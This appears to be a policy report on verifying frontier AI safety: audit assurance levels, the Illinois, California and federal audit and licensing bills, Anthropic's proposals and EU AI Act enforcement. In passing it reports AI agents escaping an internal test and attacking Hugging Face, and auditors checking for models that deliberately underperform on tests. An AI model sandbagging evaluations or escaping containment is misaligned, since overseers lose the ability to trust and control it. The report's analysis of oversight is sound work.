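| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; test logs, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
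| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

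At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, spends a limited time trying to break the safeguards, reads what the company supplies and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. This can reveal that a model writes working attack code under standard tests, or that a safeguard plainly fails. It cannot rule out abilities that only skilled and patient testers would find, or a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. The findings apply to one system and soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk to be among the first audits at this level, but acknowledge that some other professions would not call it an audit.

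An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's word. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, spends longer attacking the safeguards, and looks for signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on tests. Statistical patterns in a model's output can confirm that customers are using the version the auditor examined. The auditor can detect carelessness, selective reporting and broken procedures in the areas sampled, but a company determined to lie could still hide an entire model.

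AAL-3 gives the auditor authority to examine anything. Automated monitoring tracks the company's models and use of computing power, so the auditor should notice any major training run the company did not disclose. Certificates lapse when something important changes. An auditor can rule out most concealment this way, but a reader who thinks the company would cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on the result when the stakes are very high.

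AAL-4 is designed to satisfy that reader. It borrows from arms control verification, and governments might one day use it to check compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China. Several teams with no ties to each other work in parallel. Inspectors arrive unannounced, engineers take apart hardware samples to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing power. Auditors should be able to find even fairly small secret training runs.

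Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer reach at least AAL-1 and that the few leading companies aim for AAL-2 soon. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for both of these levels depend on heavy spending by others soon, so the dates are closer to targets than to forecasts.

The frequency of audits matters as well as their depth. Management and safety culture change slowly, so a review once or twice a year may be enough. New models and serious incidents call for a review when they arise. Filters and settings can change any day, and only continuous monitoring would catch those changes.

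### Checking one promise at two levels

Suppose a developer's protocol says that a safety committee will review the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and confirm that the safeguards are adequate before the company releases a model or uses it widely in-house. The clause is invented, but California, New York and Illinois all require protocols to cover this subject. The company has just released a model, and an auditor wants to know whether it kept its promise.

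At AAL-1, the auditor asks for an organisation chart, the committee's decision on this model and a written statement that the review took place. The auditor interviews the head of the committee and then tests the model for a few weeks, with the safety filters on and off. If the committee recorded that the model had little hacking ability and the auditor quickly gets working attack code out of it, something has gone wrong. If the tests don't contradict the committee's record, the auditor reports finding no sign of a breach. That conclusion assumes that the paperwork is accurate, the committee saw all the relevant results, and it reviewed the same version that customers now use.

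At AAL-2, the auditor can check each of those assumptions. The test logs might show that the last tests ended two days after the committee approved the model. The auditor might rerun some tests and get worse results than the committee saw, because staff had shown the committee only the best of five runs. An engineer might mention in an interview that colleagues had used the model widely for three weeks before the committee met, which would breach the part of the clause on in-house use. A comparison of outputs might show that the company had since replaced the approved version with a newer one.

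Each of these discoveries would reveal a breach, or at least be a reason to ask more questions, and an AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed them all. The AAL-2 auditor could still miss an undisclosed second model or carefully forged logs.

Suppose the auditor finds that the committee met on time, saw honest results and confirmed that the safeguards were adequate. The company has complied with its protocol and gets a clean report, even if the committee was wrong about the safeguards and the model is unsafe. To check the committee's judgment, an auditor would have to test the safeguards and decide how good they need to be, and the clause gives no standard for that.

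### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Most of the law resembles California's and New York's, including the ten topics a protocol must cover and the $500 million revenue threshold. The audit is the main addition, and *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes it as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification.

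The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer must also publish and follow a protocol from the same day. The audit provisions set no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

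The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on protocols. Because that section requires developers to follow their own protocols, the audit covers the promises in them. It also covers the duties to publish transparency reports and to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. Developers also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could have to examine, to some extent, whether their claims about risk are justified. If a company states publicly that its model poses little risk, an auditor can reasonably ask what evidence it had.

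Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Standards for AI are still at an early stage, so the first auditors will probably have to borrow from financial auditing.

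#### Access and contents

Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. They may make the auditor read sensitive material on their premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and require confidentiality. The act does not mention access to the models. An auditor could argue that checking a reported test result requires rerunning the test, and a developer could reply that "materials" means documents. Illinois has not specified anything like an assurance level, so one company's audit could be a thorough AAL-2 exercise and another's a review of paperwork.

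The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material departures from the requirements, with an explanation and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
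- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Assessing internal controls may be the most useful part of an audit, because a company can follow every written step and still ignore its safety team.

#### What the public and the state will see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds (such as trade secrets and public safety) as for other documents. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

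DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full audit report. The act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during investigations. The design is weakest here, because the company decides what to redact from the report of an auditor who is there to see what the company has redacted. A developer would struggle to argue that a finding of non-compliance is a trade secret, but it could remove much of the evidence behind the finding.

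The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit could cost $1 million or more, so the first penalty might be no more than a company saved by refusing to hire an auditor. Bad publicity and the larger penalties for repeat violations will probably give companies more reason to comply.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California has started with the auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills to create a framework for outside evaluation, CIO Dive reported. Senator Jerry McNerney sponsored SB 813, and Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405.

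SB 813, in the final text that CalMatters publishes, creates a class of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO), that the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designation. It must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and freedom from its clients' control, and decide how to suspend or remove IVOs that fall short. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

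However, the law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The main legal benefit for a company that chooses to do so would come if someone sued it over harm from an AI system, because an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

An early draft would have made certification a defence to claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could challenge. The final law leaves the court to weigh the evidence, so companies have less reason to volunteer for certification, but a certificate cannot block a valid claim.

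Legislators also changed what an auditor would judge. One draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version instead refers to a company's internal controls, processes and systems for complying with state law. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July would have set up a commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and requires the agency to consider existing standards.

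AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone selling or conducting an audit of AI controls for compliance with state law must first join a public register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

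California's AB 1405 requires auditors to state what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access, which would help readers distinguish a shallow audit from a deep one. Illinois asks for the auditor's methods but does not explicitly require these disclosures. However, California's auditors deliver the report to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it.

#### The audits California dropped

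California's legislature has come close to requiring audits several times. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor each year to check compliance with their own protocols, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. Legislators also removed audit clauses from SB 503, on biased AI in health care, and SB 243, on companion chatbots. An earlier version of AB 1064, on children's use of companion chatbots, also contained an audit clause, and Newsom vetoed that bill. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that no bill requiring AI audits had become law in the state, though three were still pending. One of them, AB 1018, covered automated systems that help make consequential decisions about people. Such systems are much closer to the subject of the *Blueprint* than frontier models are.

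Business groups including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had offered an explanation for these failures in a letter opposing AB 1405, arguing that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The committee took this to mean that the main obstacle was uncertainty over who could audit and by what standard, rather than a lack of interest in audits. California's two new laws should gradually weaken the objection. But the register will open a year after the Illinois mandate takes effect, so the first test of whether enough competent auditors exist will come in Illinois.

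Other states may follow California's model. Virginia, for instance, has passed a law directing officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible.

### The FRONTIER Act: two questions, two auditors

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would have made large developers hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would have checked compliance with the law and judged whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. The next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22, split this work in two.

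Under the July text, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own protocol, much as in Illinois. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The revenue threshold is far lower than the states' $500 million a year, so the bill could cover a company that spends heavily on research but has little to sell yet.

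Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an IVO to assess whether their protocol, management, monitoring and safeguards were good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

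An official in the Department of Commerce would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out their tests, methods and how they would make developers correct problems. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Illinois has nothing comparable. This rule would give IVOs a strong reason to report every weakness they find, though it might also deter good organisations from applying.

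The July text required the Department of Commerce to set minimum requirements for protocols and assessments, but each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods for the department to approve. The IVOs would therefore decide much of what "adequate" means. The bill has changed since July, and Congress has not passed it.

### Should auditors judge compliance or safety?

Supporters of compliance audits can point to a clear standard, the developer's own protocol. Two competent auditors reading the same clause and records should usually reach the same answer, and the developer knows in advance what they will check. Judging safety is much harder. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement about which risks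 are most important. The business groups that opposed AB 1405 also wanted clear standards that companies and courts could rely on. Without clear standards, a private auditor would in effect decide how much danger the public should accept.

The FRONTIER Act's test would be hard to apply because an IVO would have to estimate the probability that a model contributes to a disaster unlike any that has happened, and weigh it against benefits that nobody has yet seen. Two careful assessors could reach defensible estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

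But the value of a compliance audit depends on the promises it covers. Vague promises are easier to keep than precise ones, so compulsory audits may give companies another reason to write vague protocols. Compliance also doesn't guarantee that a model works. Epic's sepsis model might well have passed if an auditor had checked only whether the company followed its own procedure and did the arithmetic correctly. People may also take "passed its audit" to mean "safe", just as financial auditors have long struggled with the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud.

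Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Best practice gives the auditor a standard that the company did not write, but the whole industry may be doing too little. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful safety standards.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a different way to bring in outside judgement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the proposal, the law would require developers to give an independent evaluator their full risk report and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would assess the risks itself and publish a review of the report, covering how rigorous the analysis was, whether the redactions were appropriate, and which of the developer's main claims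 it disputed. It would generally be free to publish any concerns, including about the developer's conduct during the review, but not confidential details.

Anthropic has an interest in this approach, since it is already used to outside reviews and can afford them more easily than a smaller competitor. Still, the approach seems the most workable for now. An auditor can give a yes-or-no answer on compliance, for which a standard exists, and a reasoned opinion on safety, for which none does. Legislators would not have to define "safe enough" first, and readers could compare different evaluators' opinions over time. Illinois could achieve most of this by requiring its audit reports to include a published opinion on whether the protocol is adequate.

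An auditor's opinion would have no direct legal force. An Illinois auditor who concludes that a developer has ignored its protocol can describe the breach and recommend improvements, but the model will stay on sale unless the developer withdraws it or someone else has the power to intervene.

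## The case for government testing with power to stop a release

No authority in Illinois, California or New York can approve frontier models or recall dangerous ones. Supporters of government testing think published information and audits will remain too weak until a public body can block or reverse a release. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models as early as 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. The federal government then turned against regulation that might slow AI down. The idea returned in 2026, when its best-known supporter in the industry was Anthropic's chief executive.

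### Amodei's argument

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that AI regulation had to go beyond transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the main dangers. Anthropic had met the same problem with its own protocol. When a company follows a rigid list of requirements, the least important ones can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's protocol. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws first, to gather evidence for more precise ones.

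Amodei thinks the evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

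Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

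The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. Amodei treats the danger to cybersecurity as proven, but writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. OpenAI's agents escaped a test that summer and broke into Hugging Face, which is some evidence about autonomy. But a regulator can know that a risk is real without knowing how to measure it, and Amodei's warning about rigid lists applies to official tests too.

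People who don't sell AI models have reached similar conclusions. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies. They also asked for compulsory independent evaluations before companies deploy a model to customers or their own staff. The letter doesn't expressly ask for a veto over releases, but it is hard to call a standard binding if a company can release a model that fails it. Senator Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves, and that it should not repeat that failure.

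### How aircraft and drugs reach the market

Before an airline can fly passengers on a new type of aircraft in the United States, the FAA must certify the design. The manufacturer and the agency settle which safety standards apply, and the manufacturer then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. The agency separately approves the factory's production system and certifies each aircraft. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance defines as about one per billion flight hours. If a problem appears later, the agency can order repairs or ground the fleet.

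Drug approval relies more on experiments with people. A company gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, and may begin human trials unless the agency objects within 30 days. Small trials mainly test safety and dose. Larger ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company must then produce "substantial evidence" that the drug works for the use on its label, and the FDA weighs the benefits against the risks. It can approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill. After approval, the agency can still demand further studies or withdraw the drug.

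In both systems the maker has to prove that its product is safe, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the product stays off the market. With most other consumer goods, a company can sell first, and the state has to show afterwards that the product is dangerous. This difference matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a product is, as is often true of a new frontier model.

Approval does not guarantee safety. The FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees because it lacks the staff to do it all. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX after Boeing gave it an incomplete account of a new flight-control system, and its safety review missed the danger. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, the FAA used its authority to ground the whole fleet for 20 months while Boeing fixed the system. No American AI regulator has comparable legal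 authority.

### What Anthropic would let the government do

Amodei's comparison suggests that a model would need a certificate before release. *Advanced AI Framework*, the detailed proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, is much milder.

It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, plus a system card when they release a model that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards than earlier ones. An independent evaluator would regularly review the latest risk report, as in the Anthropic proposal that California's legislators considered. To stop companies choosing the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones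 at random.

Anthropic presents the power to block models as a set of options, and the main one gives an agency four grounds for acting:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator lacked the time or access to do the work properly;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

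The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under this option, a developer could release a new model without waiting for a verdict on it. The government would have to find a reason to intervene, although the developer would have to prove that it had followed the process.

Two of the suggested safeguards against overreach would limit the agency's power further. The first would require it to ask a court for each remedy, with a faster procedure or temporary orders for imminent catastrophes. The second would let it act only on the four grounds, and never on its own assessment of risk. The FAA is not restricted in this way. Government scientists who thought a model dangerous could not act while the developer and a properly qualified evaluator disagreed. They could only challenge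 the evaluator's independence, expertise or access.

Anthropic's reason is that officials might favour some companies and punish others. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful for either governments or companies to control without checks. But the government could already restrict models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on June 12, the day after the essay appeared, the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The timing is not reliable evidence of the motive, but the order weakens the argument that leaving a release power out of the law keeps officials from interfering with models. A statute that listed the permitted reasons, required equal treatment and gave companies a quick hearing in court could make political misuse harder than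 it is today.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The state laws use nearly the same figures. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. That could be difficult with a biological risk, because even if a model gave dangerous help to anyone who asked, nobody could say when an attacker would use it.

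Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomed a test that a court can enforce, but objected that companies tend to set such tests where they can pass them. Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending thresholds exempt small developers, which weakens the more familiar worry about capture, that large companies will support expensive rules to keep out small rivals. Some of the June proposals would also hurt Anthropic. For example, compliance would give it no immunity from lawsuits, and federal law would override state law only if it was at least as strict as the strongest measures in the framework. Neely's objection is harder to answer, because a company that helps to define "imminent" and "catastrophic" can influence every later case. Legislators should get those definitions from someone else.

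### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Aviation regulators know what counts as a failure and have decades of data on it, and researchers in a drug trial can count deaths and recoveries in each group. Nobody can count how often a model contributes to a biological attack, because the rule is meant to prevent any such attack. Evaluators instead test whether a model can complete tasks that resemble parts of an attack. A regulator could require every model to score below some limit, but no one knows what limit would correspond to one disaster in a billion hours of use.

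An airliner also has a defined job. A drug has a label listing its approved uses, and the doctors who may prescribe it for other uses have medical training. A general-purpose model has no comparable list. Amodei deals with this by limiting the test to four risks. His agency would certify only that a model's chance of contributing to a few kinds of catastrophe was acceptably low. It would not certify that the model was effective, or even safe in the ordinary sense, so a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to millions of people could pass.

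Updates are a further problem. An airline can fly the same design for decades and a drug's molecule stays the same, but an AI developer can change a model's filters or give it new tools in an afternoon. Anthropic would require a new system card only for material changes, and the developer would be the first to judge what is material. The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that contain AI. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can get a plan for future modifications approved along with the device and then make those modifications without a new application. An AI regulator could do the same for routine changes and reserve full tests for new models.

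A bigger gap may be that AI systems can cause harm before release. An unfinished aircraft is unlikely to hurt the public while it sits in the factory, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, so a check just before public release would have come too late. Anthropic's proposal would not clearly have required a report of the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any theft of a model's weights, but its other conditions are much like those in California's definition, which a state official said the attack did not meet.

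In one respect, frontier models need advance checks more than aircraft do. The FAA can ground a fleet, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but no order can recall every copy of a model once its developer has released the weights for download.

Advance checks also take time. Amodei himself complains that drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and an AI model would be out of date long before such a process ended. A review of a frontier model could be much shorter. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But 30 days is roughly the minimum for the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, and the second level takes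 months. A regulator would therefore have to delay models for longer or decide on less evidence, unless its staff were already inside the company during development.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. The latest version of the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

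| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a release | Withhold the approval that every advanced model would need | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
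| Status | Introduced on December 3, 2026 | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act is closer to aircraft certification, since a developer could not release its model without approval. Schiff's announcement of the bill, carried by Targeted News Service, described it as "commonsense" oversight of the most dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, but say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the practical choice is partly about whether a statute should govern approval.

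Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. CAISI, which now tests models under voluntary agreements, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified amount of human oversight. In practice, it could forbid fully automated AI research. The Act would give officials more control over how a company develops AI than the other proposals would, so an official who wanted to favour one company over another could do more damage.

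In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" and reserve emergency orders for serious and immediate dangers. Maloy, one of the sponsors, emphasises clear rules and an outside check on companies' work, and wants states such as Utah to remain free to set their own safeguards.

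Either bill would need enough staff to work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint by OpenAI, points out that a release requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to examine every frontier model. An understaffed agency would have to delay good models or let dangerous ones be released. The institute also doubts that private assessors are the obvious solution, because with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than an assessment industry built from nothing. This favours the SAFE AI Act's design, if Congress funds it. The government would still have to compete with the developers for the same few specialists.

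Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the wait the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because an agency that started testing next month would have neither evaluators nor standards. The government would therefore have its most drastic power, the emergency orders, before it had the evaluators and standards to judge when to use it.

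Other proposals focus on emergencies. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Officials in California have also recommended emergency powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such proposals assume someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe, without settling what evidence would count or whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. Legislators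 could fairly easily get the procedure tested by requiring drills, but settling what evidence would count is as hard as deciding what a safe model is.

A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is more gradual. Developers of certain advanced systems would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. The department would then use the results to recommend standards, certification and licensing, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. This would at least produce the missing evidence before officials had to set a pass mark.

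In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, but only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties, and just one of them was a Republican. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

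### The European Union: recall without prior approval

The European Union already has some of these powers. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. The developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

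A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter and Amodei's proposal both cover biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The chapter's fourth main risk is harmful manipulation of people, while the proposal's is automated research.

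Signatories write a safety protocol and, for each new model, a model report that sets out the tests, the remaining risks and the reasons for going ahead. They send the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The developer can put the model on sale without the AI Office approving the report, if it judges the risk acceptable under criteria from its own protocol.

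The Code also requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it could let the newest and least familiar kinds of model reach the market with the least outside scrutiny.

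Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model's source code if necessary. It can then tell a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

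The European system therefore resembles Anthropic's proposal more than aircraft certification. A model can go on sale by default, and the Commission must justify stopping it. Before it can require measures against a systemic risk, for example, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This limits both delay and arbitrary decisions, but the public bears the risk while the Commission investigates. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so it is debatable whether it applies to an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

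#### Ordinary high-risk systems

The AI Act deals separately with the systems that the *Blueprint* raises concerns about. Its high-risk category includes AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the systems suitably accurate. They must also complete a "conformity assessment" before sale.

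For most of the listed uses, the developer carries out this assessment itself, and no outside body has to review the system first. The developer checks its own documents and quality controls, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in a public database. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor unless the developer has fully applied official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, which often involves an outside body. A sepsis model like Epic's would probably fall into that group, while software that ranks job applicants would not.

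National authorities can order companies to withdraw dangerous high-risk systems, so self-assessment isn't the only protection. But a developer can still choose the wrong measure of success, as Epic did. Good technical standards would reduce this risk by specifying what to measure, but those standards were late. The rules were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

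## The case against mandates and for voluntary testing

Opponents of mandates expect American legislators to repeat the European Union's mistake of setting deadlines before the technical standards are ready. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce object to bills that would impose standards or audits they consider premature. Free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute and the James Madison Institute worry more about how officials would use power over AI releases.

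OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's law, while trade associations opposed its audit clause. Both developers have let government testers examine their models since 2024, so a yearly audit would change less for them than for a company that has never had an outside evaluator. Trade associations also represent many companies that the Illinois law doesn't cover but a later one might.

### Is the science ready for a statute?

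If a law names a particular test, companies have to keep running it even after researchers find a better one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, acknowledges that the field has no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities. Assessors therefore design their studies differently, and their results are hard to compare. Even an assessor who repeats a developer's test may get a different result, because a model doesn't respond the same way every time and a small change in wording can shift its score.

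Anthropic made a version of this argument before it supported binding rules. In 2024 it thought the way to find the right standards for outside testing was to "prototype such a regime", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Chamber of Commerce still thinks legislators are moving too fast. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists, often for years, before they agree on a standard. The Chamber also complained that a draft of California's SB 813 did not say whether the state's new AI standards would go through ordinary rulemaking, with public comment and court review. Without those steps, companies could be judged against standards they had no proper chance to challenge.

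But a mandate doesn't have to name a test, and none of the state laws on frontier models does. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported SB 813 because a standing body could revise its standards, whereas technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. Developers also rely on today's tests when they decide whether to release a model, and they can't justify a release with results they consider too unreliable to show an auditor. The objection is strong against a fixed pass mark but much weaker against a duty to test and explain the method.

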